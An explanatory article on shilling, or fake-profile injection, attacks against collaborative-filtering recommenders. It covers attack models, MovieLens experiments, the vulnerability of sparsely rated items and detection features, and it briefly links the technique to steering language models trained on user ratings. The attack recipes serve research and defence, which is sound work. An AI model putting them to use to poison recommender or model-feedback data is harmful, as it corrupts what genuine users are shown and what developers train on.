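# Fake-profile (shilling) attacks on recommender systems and what they suggest about coordinated steering of language models

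## Collaborative filtering and the fake-profile attack

Online shops, film services and music sites have catalogues too large for anyone to look through, so they use software called a recommender system to select the items a particular user will probably like. Many of these systems rely on collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the recorded behaviour of many users, without examining the items themselves. In a shilling attack, the attacker opens a number of accounts and has each of them rate items much as an ordinary customer might, but also give top marks to the attacker's own product or bottom marks to a competitor's. The system counts these accounts as further evidence of what people like, and its recommendations to genuine users change accordingly. Computer scientists have studied the attack since 2002. Their findings are now relevant to language models too,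 because developers train some of these models on users' ratings of their responses, and a coordinated group might try to steer a model in the same way.

### How a recommender predicts a rating

Collaborative filtering starts with a table that has one row for each user and one column for each item. A filled cell holds a rating, say from 1 to 5. Most cells are empty, and the recommender's task is to estimate the missing ratings. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, used a table from MovieLens, their research group's film-recommendation site. The table had 7,463 users, 3,404 films and 999,799 ratings, so about 4 per cent of the cells were filled. Some systems have no ratings and instead infer what people like from clicks, purchases or the time they spend on a page. A profile is one row of the table, which records everything one account has rated, clicked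 or bought.

The oldest of the common methods is user-based nearest-neighbour prediction. To guess what Alice will think of a book, the system looks for people who have rated that book and whose other ratings resemble hers, and then combines their opinions. The usual measure of resemblance is the Pearson correlation. It is +1 when two users' ratings rise and fall together, near 0 when they have nothing to do with each other, and −1 when one user likes what the other dislikes. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, give the standard formula for the predicted rating *p* of user *u* for item *i*:

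$$p_{u,i} = \bar{r}_u + \frac{\sum_{v \in V} s_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i} - \bar{r}_v)}{\sum_{v \in V} |s_{u,v}|}$$

*V* is the set of neighbours, *s* is the similarity between the user and a neighbour, *r* is a rating, and a bar marks a user's average rating. The formula starts with the user's own average and adds the neighbours' deviations from their own averages for that item, weighted by similarity. Using deviations corrects for the fact that some people give fives freely and others almost never do. Mobasher and colleagues used the 20 most similar users and dropped anyone whose correlation was below 0.1. Lam and Riedl set the same limits and also shrank the correlation between users who had few rated items in common, because agreement on three films is weak evidence of shared taste.

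Item-based prediction compares columns instead of rows. Two books count as similar if the same people tend to rate them in the same way, after an adjustment for each person's average. The system then predicts Alice's rating of a book from her own ratings of the books most similar to it:

$$p_{u,i} = \frac{\sum_{j \in J} s_{i,j}\, r_{u,j}}{\sum_{j \in J} s_{i,j}}$$

where *J* is the set of similar items. An attacker has less control here. Anyone can write a whole row of the table by opening an account, but genuine users have already filled part of every column, and as Mobasher and colleagues observe, fake accounts can alter only a portion of it.

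Matrix factorisation describes every user and every item by a short list of numbers, called latent factors, rather than finding neighbours. It predicts a rating by multiplying each of the user's numbers by the item's corresponding number and adding up the products. A fitting procedure adjusts the factors until the predictions come close to the ratings already in the table. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) write that a factor may correspond to something recognisable, such as a film's quirkiness, or to nothing a person could interpret. They also report that the method beat classic nearest-neighbour techniques in the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict Netflix customers' ratings. Fake profiles add rows to the table, and fitting the factors to these rows along with the genuine ones changes the numbers that describe the attacked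 item.

### The parts of a fake profile

A fake profile that rated only the attacked item would be useless against user-based prediction. It would have no other rated items in common with Alice, so the system could not compute a meaningful correlation between them and would never count the profile among her neighbours. The attacker therefore has to add ratings of other items that reflect plausible tastes.

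*Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, 2006) divides the catalogue into four parts according to how a single fake profile treats each item. The target item normally gets the highest possible rating in a push attack, which promotes it, and the lowest in a nuke attack, which demotes it. The profile also rates filler items, which the attacker usually picks at random, to resemble a genuine user's profile. Some attacks add selected items, which the attacker chooses deliberately, such as best-sellers that many people have rated or well-liked books in the target's genre. The rest of the catalogue stays unrated. Types of attack differ in how the attacker chooses and rates the filler and selected items.

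*Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (2020) uses a convention in which every fake profile has the same selected items but different filler items, which makes the profiles look less like copies of each other. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) still uses target, selected and filler items, although its fake users may write reviews as well as leave ratings.

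Two quantities describe the scale of an attack. Attack size is the number of fake profiles as a percentage of genuine profiles (some papers give the bare number instead). Filler size is the share of the catalogue that each fake profile rates. In *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues used a smaller MovieLens table of 943 users and 1,682 films. On that table, an attack size of 1 per cent is about ten accounts, and a filler size of 5 per cent would be 84 films per account. Adding a rating to an existing account is easier for the attacker than creating another account, which may require getting through a registration page. But genuine users rarely rate more than a small fraction of a large catalogue, so, as Williams points out, a very long profile is easy to spot.

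Researchers also need a measure of an attack's success. Prediction shift is the average change the attack causes in the target item's predicted rating. Hit ratio is the share of genuine users whose top-*N* list, the *N* items the system recommends most strongly, contains the target. An attack can shift predictions without changing the hit ratio. Lam and Riedl question whether a change in the prediction for the 500th recommendation matters to a user who reads only the first ten. Similarly, a nuke attack can lower an item's predicted rating but can't reduce its hit ratio if the item was never on anyone's list.

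### Alice and Item6

Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005), in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, illustrate the attack with a small bookshop. Alice has rated four books on a scale that runs from 0 to 1, and the system has to decide whether to recommend a fifth, Item6, to her. Eve, who wants to sell Item6, has added five fake profiles to the seven genuine ones. The rows that matter for Alice are these:

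| Profile | Correlation with Alice | Item6 | Item1 | Item2 | Item3 | Item4 | Item5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | | ? | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | |
| Attack1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | |
| User3 | 0.97 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | |
| Attack4 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | |
| User4 | 0.87 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | | 0.5 |
| User2 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | | 0.2 |

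If the system uses only the most similar profile, the attack moves its prediction for Item6 from the bottom of the scale to the top. The most similar profile is User3, who gave Item6 a 0.0, before the attack and Attack1, which gave it the highest rating, afterwards.

Consulting three neighbours does not rescue Alice. Burke and colleagues say which profiles the system would pick after the attack but do not work out a prediction, so the arithmetic here is an addition to their example. It uses a plain average of the neighbours' ratings, weighted by similarity. Before the attack the three nearest neighbours are User3, User4 and User2:

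(0.97 × 0.0 + 0.87 × 0.2 + 0.33 × 0.2) ÷ (0.97 + 0.87 + 0.33) = 0.24 ÷ 2.17 ≈ 0.11

After it they are Attack1, Attack4 and User3:

(1.00 × 1.0 + 0.97 × 1.0 + 0.97 × 0.0) ÷ (1.00 + 0.97 + 0.97) = 1.97 ÷ 2.94 ≈ 0.67

The full formula, which uses deviations from each user's average, gives a higher prediction than the simpler formula before the attack (roughly 0.29) and about the same prediction after it (roughly 0.68). User3, the genuine customer whose taste is closest to Alice's, is still among the neighbours and still dislikes the book, but two fake profiles outweigh that opinion. Eve's other three profiles don't affect Alice's prediction, but they are more similar to other customers and can affect theirs.

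Eve has an unrealistic advantage in this example. Attack1 repeats Alice's own ratings exactly, and Attack4 repeats User3's, apart from Item6. Burke and colleagues call this a perfect knowledge attack and doubt that a real attacker could manage it. Williams uses a version with ratings from 1 to 5, in which none of Eve's three profiles copies a genuine customer. The nearest-neighbour prediction for Alice still rises from 2 to 5. In a companion example, Eve attacks a competitor's book, and Alice's predicted rating falls from a neutral 3 to 1. Real systems have far more users and consult more neighbours, so experiments are needed to find how many fake profiles it takes to change their predictions.

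The damage may also outlast the first bad recommendation. Lam and Riedl cite an earlier experiment in which Cosley and colleagues showed manipulated predictions to people, who tended to rate items closer to the prediction whether or not it was accurate. It is unclear whether they changed their minds or only changed the ratings they reported, but the effect on the recommender is the same. If Alice sees a high prediction for Item6 and rates the book a little higher because of it, her genuine profile now supports Eve's claim too.

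### Why operators cannot simply shut attackers out

In most information systems, an unknown person who could change how the system behaves would have broken in. Burke and colleagues point out that a recommender is different because it is meant to change its behaviour in response to the public's choices. Eve opens accounts and rates books, as the shop invites everyone to do, so she doesn't need to steal a password or exploit a programming error. Her ratings are insincere, but no single rating can reveal that.

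Williams concludes that no collaborative system could be completely immune as long as new profiles can affect its output. Operators can make accounts harder to open, for example with a captcha, a puzzle meant to block automated sign-ups. This makes attacks more expensive, although Williams notes that cheap outsourced labour can solve the puzzles. It also drives away genuine users, whose ratings the system needs. Harder registration doesn't protect a recommender that learns from website logs, because visitors can leave a trace there without registering.

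The operator also cannot simply discard odd-looking profiles. One of the main strengths of collaborative filtering is serving people with unusual tastes by finding the few others who share them, and a filter strict enough to remove every suspicious profile would remove some of these people too. Williams thinks it may be unrealistic to expect every account to be classified correctly. He sets a more modest, economic goal of making attacks take more knowledge, effort and time than the gains are worth.

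### The name, and what it does not cover

O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre began the study of these attacks in 2002 with *Promoting Recommendations: An Attack on Collaborative Filtering*. Researchers had been comparing algorithms mainly by accuracy. The three argued that researchers should also measure robustness, the ability to predict well from noisy data, and that the noise to plan for was the kind a malicious user would choose. Burke and colleagues took the terms "push" and "nuke" from later work by the same group.

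The common name, "shilling", comes from Lam and Riedl, who extended the experiments to a second algorithm and found it much harder to manipulate. A shill is an accomplice who poses as an enthusiastic customer. Lam and Riedl applied the word to a group of users, "human or agent", who enter a recommender to vouch for an item. Williams prefers "profile injection" because promoting a product is only one use of the technique. Both names are still in use.

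Shilling overlaps with several other kinds of deception, including written fake reviews, which are meant to persuade readers. Lam and Riedl mention that Sony Pictures admitted in 2001 to advertising films with quotations from nonexistent critics, and these quotations could work only on people who read them. A fake profile instead targets the recommender's calculation, so Alice need never see it or know that the account exists. An attack can combine both, as with the fake users in the 2025 work who post reviews alongside their ratings.

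Sybil accounts are many accounts secretly run by one party. They are the obvious way to carry out a shilling attack, but people also use them to rig polls or spread spam, where no recommender is involved. Shilling does not strictly require them. Lam and Riedl's definition would also cover a publisher paying a hundred real customers to rate its book dishonestly, each from their own single account. Checking that every account belongs to a different person would stop Eve but not these customers.

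Data poisoning means corrupting a model by corrupting the data it learns from, and shilling is one form of it. Recent papers do not always distinguish the two. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024), for example, puts shilling, profile injection and data poisoning under a single heading. The narrower term is still useful because it specifies what the attacker can do. A data poisoner might be an insider who edits stored records, or someone who tampers with a dataset before a developer downloads it. In the attacks that Lam and Riedl consider, the attacker can only add new users and their ratings, and cannot change the ratings of genuine users.

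## Attack types and how many fake profiles they need

An attacker who can only open new accounts has to decide how many to open and what each should rate besides the target. Eve had copies of her customers' profiles, which few real attackers could get. From 2004 onwards, researchers looked for profiles that an outsider could build from public information, and measured how much a given number of them would change a recommender's output. Much of this work came from Lam and Riedl's group at the University of Minnesota and from a group at DePaul University in Chicago, which produced the papers by Burke and colleagues, Mobasher and colleagues, and Williams.

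### Five kinds of fake profile

Williams sets out five standard attacks, which differ in what the attacker must know and in how the fake accounts rate their selected and filler items:

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Selected items | Filler items (chosen at random) | Target item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | The average rating across the whole site | None | Rated around the site average | Highest or lowest rating |
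| Average | The average rating of each filler item | None | Each rated around its own average | Highest or lowest rating |
| Bandwagon | Which items are very popular, and the site average | Very popular items, highest rating | Rated around the site average | Highest rating |
| Segment | Which items a particular audience likes | Those items, highest rating | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
| Love/hate | Nothing | None | Highest rating | Lowest rating |

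For the random attack, Lam and Riedl drew the filler ratings from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.1, which matched MovieLens ratings as a whole. An outsider could estimate both numbers from a sample of users. Because the ratings are random, a profile's correlation with a genuine user should be close to zero, but some correlations will be higher by chance. The average MovieLens user had rated 134 films. By a rough calculation, a random profile that shares 134 films with such a user has about a one-in-eight chance of exceeding the 0.1 correlation cut-off for neighbours, so about a dozen of every 100 such profiles will qualify.

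The average attack improves on these odds. Most people like films that are generally well liked and dislike those that aren't, so a profile that follows each film's average rating will agree a little with almost everybody. The attacker needs to know the average for every filler item. Many sites publish these averages, including the Internet Movie Database for films. Mobasher and colleagues report that, against a user-based system, averages for a small part of the catalogue work just as well as averages for all of it.

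In a bandwagon attack, the attacker relies on a few items getting most of the attention in any consumer market. If Eve's fake accounts praise the current best-sellers, they will have books in common with most of the shop's customers, many of whom liked those books too. She can find the titles on any best-seller list. Williams used the five films with the most ratings in the MovieLens data, including *Star Wars* and *Titanic*, and confirmed from outside sources that an attacker without the data would have known they were popular.

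The segment attack promotes an item to one audience. In Williams's example, Eve has written a fantasy book for children and wants it recommended to people who buy Harry Potter books. Recommending it to readers of motorcycle repair manuals would sell few copies and might prompt complaints that lead the shop to investigate. Her fake accounts therefore give the highest rating to her own book and the audience's favourites, and the lowest to a random selection of other items.

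Love/hate profiles are the crudest of the five. They give the competitor's book the lowest rating and every filler item the highest. The likely reason they can do so much damage is that the formula for user-based prediction uses each neighbour's deviation from their own average. A profile with fifty 5s and a single 1 averages about 4.9, so its rating of the target counts as almost four points below normal. If the fifty fillers averaged 3.6 instead, the same 1 would count as only about two and a half points below normal.

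None of these attacks requires access to individual customers' ratings. O'Mahony et al. (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could succeed even when the attacker knew little about the items and ratings in a system.

### Measuring the effect

For a target item *i* and a set of genuine users *U*, Mobasher and colleagues define prediction shift and hit ratio as

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\left(p'_{u,i} - p_{u,i}\right) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{HitRatio}_i = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} H_{u,i}$$

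where *p* is a predicted rating before the attack and *p′* the same prediction afterwards. *H* is 1 if the item is on the user's top-*N* list and 0 if it is not. When researchers attack several items, they average the results over all of them.

Lam and Riedl introduced another measure, expected top-*N* occupancy, which is the average number of target items on a user's top-*N* list. It is an expected number because a site displays items with the same predicted rating in arbitrary order. In their example, one target item is second on a user's top-five list, and another is tied with two ordinary items for the last two places. The first target counts as 1. The second would make the list in two of every three random orderings, so it counts as 2/3, and the user's occupancy is 1.67. If there are no ties, occupancy equals the hit ratio for a single target and the sum of the 22 hit ratios for 22 targets.

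Prediction shift can make an attack look stronger or weaker than the other two measures do. Suppose a film needs a predicted rating of 4.5 to appear on any user's list. An attack that lifts a film from 2 to 3 for every user has a prediction shift of 1.0 but leaves the hit ratio at zero. Another attack lifts a film from 4.4 to 4.6 for three users in ten and changes nothing for the rest. Its prediction shift is 0.06, yet the hit ratio rises from zero to 0.3. In practice, the threshold can also move. Fake profiles rate filler items too, so an attack may change the predictions for films competing with the target, as Mobasher and colleagues note.

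Hit ratio and occupancy don't fully describe what an attacker wants either. A publisher may gain little from getting a romance novel onto a list if competing books are there too. Burke and colleagues suggest assigning every possible set of recommendations a value to the attacker, multiplying each value by its probability, and comparing the total before and after the attack. If every appearance of the target on a list is worth the same and nothing else counts, this is roughly equivalent to measuring how often the target appears.

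### Twenty-five to a hundred accounts on MovieLens

Lam and Riedl's experiment had 24 runs, one for each combination of two algorithms (user-based and item-based), two attacks (random and average), two aims (push and nuke) and three numbers of fake accounts (25, 50 and 100). It used their MovieLens table of 7,463 users and 3,404 films. In every run, the fake accounts, or shills, attacked the same 22 films at once, ranging from a film with no ratings to one with 2,654.

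Each shill rated every film in the catalogue. Both algorithms reduce the similarity between profiles that have few ratings in common, and earlier work had shown that short profiles did badly for this reason. Lam and Riedl did not try to limit the effort the attacks required or make them inconspicuous. They measured occupancy on top-40 lists because the median of the 137,991 MovieLens recommendation searches they examined ended within the first 40 films.

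Before any attack, the average user's top-40 list contained 0.57 of the 22 targets on the user-based system and 0.24 on the item-based one. The table below shows how many targets the list contained after each push attack, calculated from Lam and Riedl's percentages. The last column shows the change in the system's average prediction error.

| System | Attack | Shills | Prediction shift | Rise in top-40 occupancy | Occupancy after attack | Change in mean absolute error |
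|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 25 | 0.499 | 711% | 4.6 | 0.002 |
| User-based | Random | 50 | 0.671 | 1,190% | 7.4 | 0.004 |
| User-based | Random | 100 | 0.830 | 1,649% | 10.0 | 0.009 |
| User-based | Average | 25 | 1.032 | 1,286% | 7.9 | 0.006 |
| User-based | Average | 50 | 1.189 | 1,674% | 10.1 | 0.011 |
| User-based | Average | 100 | 1.300 | 1,918% | 11.5 | 0.019 |
| Item-based | Random | 25 | 0.030 | 150% | 0.60 | 0.002 |
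| Item-based | Random | 50 | 0.053 | 171% | 0.65 | 0.002 |
| Item-based | Random | 100 | 0.069 | 229% | 0.79 | 0.004 |
| Item-based | Average | 25 | 0.363 | 158% | 0.62 | 0.002 |
| Item-based | Average | 50 | 0.426 | 154% | 0.61 | 0.004 |
| Item-based | Average | 100 | 0.471 | 117% | 0.52 | 0.010 |

On the user-based system, 25 average-attack accounts, or one for every 299 genuine users, raised the targets' predicted ratings by more than a point on a five-point scale. Quadrupling the accounts to 100 added only about another quarter of a point. With 100 accounts, the average target went from being on about 3 per cent of users' 40-item lists to about 52 per cent, so the 22 targets filled between 11 and 12 places on a typical list.

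The item-based system was much harder to manipulate. The 100 average-attack shills shifted its predictions by 0.47, slightly less than 25 random shills did on the user-based system. The large percentages in the occupancy column start from a very low base, and even the strongest push left fewer than one target on the average list.

Prediction shift and occupancy differ most on the item-based system. One hundred random-attack shills shifted predictions by only 0.07 but more than tripled occupancy. The average attack shifted predictions almost seven times as far but only about doubled occupancy. Going from 25 to 100 average-attack accounts increased the prediction shift but reduced the gain in occupancy. Lam and Riedl also measured how many predictions reached the top of the scale. This measure showed almost no effect from any push on the item-based system, which rarely predicts extreme ratings.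 They advise against relying on it alone.

Attempts to demote the films had less predictable results. With 100 average-attack shills, predictions fell by 0.96 on the user-based system and 0.36 on the item-based one, and the targets lost 75 and 71 per cent of their places on top-40 lists. The item-based system therefore did little to protect the targets' list places, which matter more than predicted ratings to someone reading a list, although few of the targets had been on lists to begin with. The random nuke attack backfired against the item-based system, slightly raising the targets' predicted ratings and putting them on more lists. Lam and Riedl weren't sure why, but in small test cases they saw attacks that demoted an item for some users while promoting it for others.

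An internal reviewer suggested that the user-based system was easy to attack because it used only 20 neighbours, so a few shills could displace the genuine ones. Lam and Riedl repeated some of the runs with 500 neighbours. The results hardly changed, and the larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to manipulate overall.

The last column of the table shows that the attacks had little effect on the system's accuracy. Mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings, rose by no more than 0.023 in any of the 24 runs. This is partly because the 22 target films had only 10,010 genuine ratings between them, about 1 per cent of the data. If an attack moved every prediction for those films by 1.3 points and no others, the average error over the genuine ratings could rise by no more than about 0.013. An operator who watched only this figure could easily miss an attack that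 had taken over a quarter of the recommendation list.

Lam and Riedl did not claim that operators could never detect an attack this way. The increases were small, but some matched the differences that researchers treat as significant when they compare algorithms. Users would probably notice even less than operators, since MovieLens displayed predictions only in half-star steps.

### A small share of accounts, a large share of data

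One hundred shills were 1.3 per cent of all accounts in Lam and Riedl's experiment, which makes the attack sound tiny. But each of them rated all 3,404 films, about 25 times as many as the average genuine user. Together they added 340,400 ratings to the 999,799 genuine ones:

340,400 ÷ (999,799 + 340,400) ≈ 25 per cent of the resulting data

Even in the 25-account attack, the shills made up 0.3 per cent of accounts but supplied nearly 8 per cent of the ratings. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a small group of extraordinarily active accounts, and does not show that 1.3 per cent of users could have had the same effect by rating a typical number of films. Lam and Riedl point out that an operator could easily have spotted these shills by looking for accounts with an unreasonable number of ratings.

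The DePaul experiments used much shorter profiles. On the smaller MovieLens table of 100,000 ratings, Williams attacked 50 randomly chosen films one at a time and measured the effect on 50 users. At an attack size of 5 per cent, or about 47 accounts, the average attack raised the target's predicted rating by about 1.7 on a user-based system. Its filler size was 3 per cent, so each fake account rated about 50 films, compared with an average of 106 for genuine users. The random attack, with a filler size of 6 per cent, raised the predicted rating by a little over 1.4. The average rating on MovieLens was 3.6, so a shift of 1.5 would lift an ordinary film to the top of the scale.

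In this average attack, the fake accounts made up almost 5 per cent of all accounts but supplied only about 2,400 ratings, or 2.3 per cent of the data. An attack can therefore have a large effect on a user-based system with far less than a quarter of the data. The two prediction shifts can't safely be compared directly, partly because the DePaul attack used a larger share of accounts than Lam and Riedl's. Also, 33 of Williams's 50 targets had 50 ratings or fewer, so 47 fake ratings nearly equalled or outnumbered the genuine ones, whereas only 10 of Lam and Riedl's 22 targets had so few.

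Williams also found that the bandwagon attack, again with a filler size of 3 per cent, did almost as well as the average attack. The bandwagon attack is easier to carry out because the attacker needs only a list of popular items and a rough idea of the site's average rating, instead of the average rating of every filler item.

The ranking of attacks changed when the aim was to demote a film. In Williams's tests, love/hate profiles did the most damage, even though they require no knowledge of the system. The random attack was weaker than the average attack for pushing but stronger for nuking. Earlier researchers had assumed that nuke attacks would mirror push attacks. An operator can't assume that attackers will need good information about the catalogue, or that the attack that best promotes a film will also be the best way to demote a rival.

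### How the segment attack reached item-based systems

Lam and Riedl recommended that operators use item-based prediction, which was often as accurate as the user-based method and withstood the attacks far better. They also suspected that attacks aimed at particular groups of users would be more effective than attacks on everyone, but they had not tested any.

Burke and colleagues explained why the average attack worked poorly against item-based systems. These systems compare columns of the ratings table, so Eve has to make the target's column resemble the columns for books that Alice likes. Average-attack profiles add similar, fairly constant values to each column, which does little to bring the target closer to Alice's favourites in particular. Eve would do better with profiles that always give the target and Alice's favourites the same high ratings and give other books different ones.

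They illustrated this with the bookshop from the earlier example. Alice has given Item1 a 1.0, Item2 a 0.2, and Items 3 and 4 a 0.6 each. Eve adds five fake profiles, which change the similarity of each book to Item6 as follows:

| | Item1 | Item2 | Item3 | Item4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's rating | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Similarity to Item6 before the attack | −0.78 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
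| Similarity to Item6 after the attack | 0.77 | −0.09 | 0.92 | 0.11 |

Burke and colleagues stop at the similarities, but the item-based formula turns them into predictions. Ignoring negative similarities, as the DePaul and Minnesota systems did, the prediction for Item6 before the attack is

(0.09 × 0.2 + 0.14 × 0.6 + 0.38 × 0.6) ÷ (0.09 + 0.14 + 0.38) ≈ 0.54

and afterwards it is

(0.77 × 1.0 + 0.92 × 0.6 + 0.11 × 0.6) ÷ (0.77 + 0.92 + 0.11) ≈ 0.77

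Item1, the book Alice likes best, did not affect the first prediction but is weighted heavily in the second. Her ratings are unchanged, but the system now counts her high rating of Item1 as a reason to recommend Item6.

This attack requires Eve to know what Alice likes, and she would have to build a new set of profiles for every customer. Mobasher and colleagues avoided this problem with the segment attack, which targets a group of people with similar tastes, whose favourites are easy to guess. Burke and colleagues had earlier sketched a version that also demotes competing books in the same genre. They saw that this would be hard to do with a single set of profiles, because fans of the genre like the competing books and so would not resemble accounts that disliked them. In the segment attack, the fake profiles give the competing books high ratings, and the attacker tries only to get the promoted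 book recommended alongside them.

The low filler ratings matter because the system measures each rating against the profile's own average before it compares items. Suppose a profile gives a 5 to the target and to three films popular with the segment, and a 1 to 50 others. Its average is about 1.3, so the target and the three films are all 3.7 points above it. Each such profile is strong evidence that people who like those three films also like the target. If the fillers were rated around 3.6, the four films would be only about 1.3 points above the average, and the evidence would be much weaker.

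Mobasher and colleagues tested the attack on fans of horror films. They chose *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds* from public lists, and counted users as part of the segment if they had rated at least three of the five 4 or 5. On the item-based system, the attack had some effect on users in general and a much larger one on the horror fans, for whom it worked better than any attack the group had previously tried against item-based systems. They report most results as charts, but the scales give a rough idea of the difference. The hit-ratio scale goes no higher than 0.03 for the average and bandwagon attacks, even for lists of 50 films, but goes up to 0.6 for the segment attack at an attack size of 1 per cent, or about nine accounts.

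A second segment, built around films starring Harrison Ford, gave similar results. The researchers also varied how strictly they defined the horror segment, requiring users to have liked one, two or three of the five films. The attack worked best on users who had liked three, but it still strongly affected those who had liked two, so an attacker would not need to identify an audience very precisely.

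Williams found that the same kind of attack also had its largest effect on horror fans when it targeted a user-based system with a filler size of 3 per cent. Averaged over all users, its effect was well below that of the average attack. An evaluation that reported only the effect over all users would make the segment attack look weak, even though it reached the people most likely to want the film.

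Item-based prediction therefore protects much better against attacks aimed at all users than against attacks aimed at a chosen group. *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007) reports a larger set of simulations in which both user-based and item-based algorithms were highly vulnerable to particular attacks. It suggests that hybrid algorithms, which combine several recommendation methods, may be more robust.

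### Why items with few ratings are easiest to push

The number of genuine ratings a film already has can matter as much as the number of fake accounts. In Lam and Riedl's experiment, 100 shills would supply 93 per cent of the ratings for a target film that started with 8, but less than 4 per cent for the one that started with 2,654. The user-based algorithm can choose neighbours only from accounts that have rated the film. For the first film, genuine users can fill at most 8 of the 20 neighbour places, and shills can take the rest if they are similar enough to the user. For the second, shills have to compete with thousands of genuine profiles.

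The results fit this explanation in one condition. When 100 average-attack shills pushed films on the user-based system, films with fewer ratings before the attack were easier to push onto lists. The number of earlier ratings was closely related to the change in a film's top-40 occupancy, with an r² of 0.874, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

This figure comes from only 22 films, and popularity had little to do with prediction shift, or with occupancy on the item-based system. Lam and Riedl had also expected films that divided opinion to be easier to manipulate, but found no such relationship in either system. A film's average rating was related to its prediction shift on both systems, but not to the change in its occupancy.

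The finding about occupancy still matters commercially, because every new product starts with no ratings, and that is when its maker has the most to gain from a recommendation. Williams likewise found that sparsely rated items were the most vulnerable, although attacks on fairly popular items could succeed too.

Companies could make the problem worse by trying to protect their customers' privacy. Lam and Riedl, in *Privacy, Shilling, and The Value of Information in Recommender Systems*, consider a recommender that keeps only the ratings it needs from each person. They warn that every item might then have few enough ratings to be an easy target. The change could also hinder attackers, who would have to work out which of their fake ratings the system would keep. They raise both as open questions and do not test them.

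A later experiment suggests that sparse data can make attacks easier across several algorithms. Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra (2019), in *Assessing the Impact of a User-Item Collaborative Attack on Class of Users*, tried to push an item into a particular user's top ten. They used a MovieLens table with 6,040 users and about a million ratings, and a sample from Yelp, where customers rate restaurants and other businesses. The Yelp sample had 5,135 users but only 24,809 ratings, or about 5 per business, compared with about 270 per film on MovieLens.

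In the stronger of the researchers' two attacks, the attacker knows some users whose tastes resemble the victim's and gives high ratings to the items most popular among those users. The table shows how often the target reached the victim's top ten, averaged over attacks with 2, 10, 20 and 50 fake profiles. The researchers split victims into less active and more active users at the median number of ratings.

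| Algorithm | MovieLens, less active | MovieLens, more active | Yelp, less active | Yelp, more active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based neighbours | 62% | 46% | 85% | 88% |
| Item-based neighbours | 30% | 13% | 63% | 74% |
| SLIM (learned links between items) | 60% | 25% | 79% | 85% |
| Matrix factorisation | 16% | 18% | 40% | 43% |

Every algorithm was easier to manipulate on the Yelp data. One reason may be that businesses had so few ratings that even ten fake accounts could outnumber the genuine customers who had rated the target, though other differences between the data sets may also have contributed. Deldjoo and colleagues focus instead on which users were most affected. On MovieLens, the attack worked better on less active users with three of the four algorithms, but on Yelp it worked better on more active users with all four. They suspect this reversal is due to sparse ratings,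 since an inactive Yelp user may have rated so few businesses that an attacker has almost nothing to imitate.

Matrix factorisation held up best against these small attacks, but its advantage shrank as the attacks grew. When Deldjoo and colleagues used 200 or 500 fake profiles on MovieLens (roughly 3 to 8 per cent of the number of genuine users), the target reached the top ten for 81 per cent of less active victims and 60 per cent of more active ones. Mobasher et al., at DePaul, had earlier seen an advantage in other methods that build a model of the ratings first. In *Model-Based Collaborative Filtering as a Defense Against Profile Injection Attacks*, they found that two algorithms that group similar users into segments were considerably more stable than nearest-neighbour prediction.

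## How fake profiles are detected

Fake profiles differ from genuine ones because attackers want each fake account to change recommendations as much as possible. A pattern across an account's whole profile, or one that many accounts share, might expose a fake account, although no single rating does.

An operator can act on such evidence without closing accounts. Williams multiplied each neighbour's similarity by one minus the estimated probability that the neighbour was fake, so suspicious profiles counted for less. He got better results by classifying each profile as real or fake and ignoring the suspected fakes when making predictions.

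### Features of a single profile

Detectors usually start by reducing each profile to a few numbers, called features. The raw ratings are hard to use because most are missing, and a detector that used them would need examples of every attack on every possible target. Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir proposed two of the standard features in 2005.

One of them, rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA), measures how far a profile's ratings are from each item's average. It gives more weight to disagreement about items that few people have rated:

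$$\mathrm{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{i \in P_u} \frac{|r_{u,i} - \bar{r}_i|}{m_i}$$

*P* is the set of items that user *u* has rated, *n* is the number of those items, *r̄* is an item's average rating, and *m* is the number of ratings the item has received. If a film has ten ratings and an average of 2.5, a fake account that gives it a 5 adds 2.5 ÷ 10 = 0.25 to the sum. The same disagreement about a film with 500 ratings adds only 0.005. Both the target and the filler items can raise the figure, because attackers pick filler items at random from a catalogue in which most items are obscure, whereas genuine users mostly rate popular ones. Williams also used a variant (WDMA) that divides by the square of the number of ratings, which gives obscure items still more weight.

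The other feature from 2005, degree of similarity with top neighbours (DegSim), is a profile's average similarity to its *k* nearest neighbours:

$$\mathrm{DegSim}_u = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \in N_k(u)} s_{u,v}$$

Williams found that how closely fake profiles resemble their neighbours depends on the attack. Researchers had expected fakes to resemble their 25 closest neighbours more than genuine users resemble theirs, partly because some of those neighbours would be other fakes. Williams averaged similarity over 450 neighbours, about half the users in his data. Long random-attack profiles were unusually unlike most users, and short average-attack profiles were unusually similar to them. The feature did poorly on profiles of ordinary length. A second version, which used only the two nearest neighbours and discounted pairs with few rated items in common, worked better on profiles covering 10 to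 40 per cent of the catalogue.

Length variance measures how far the number of ratings in a profile is from the average:

$$\mathrm{LengthVar}_u = \frac{|n_u - \bar{n}|}{\sum_{v}(n_v - \bar{n})^2}$$

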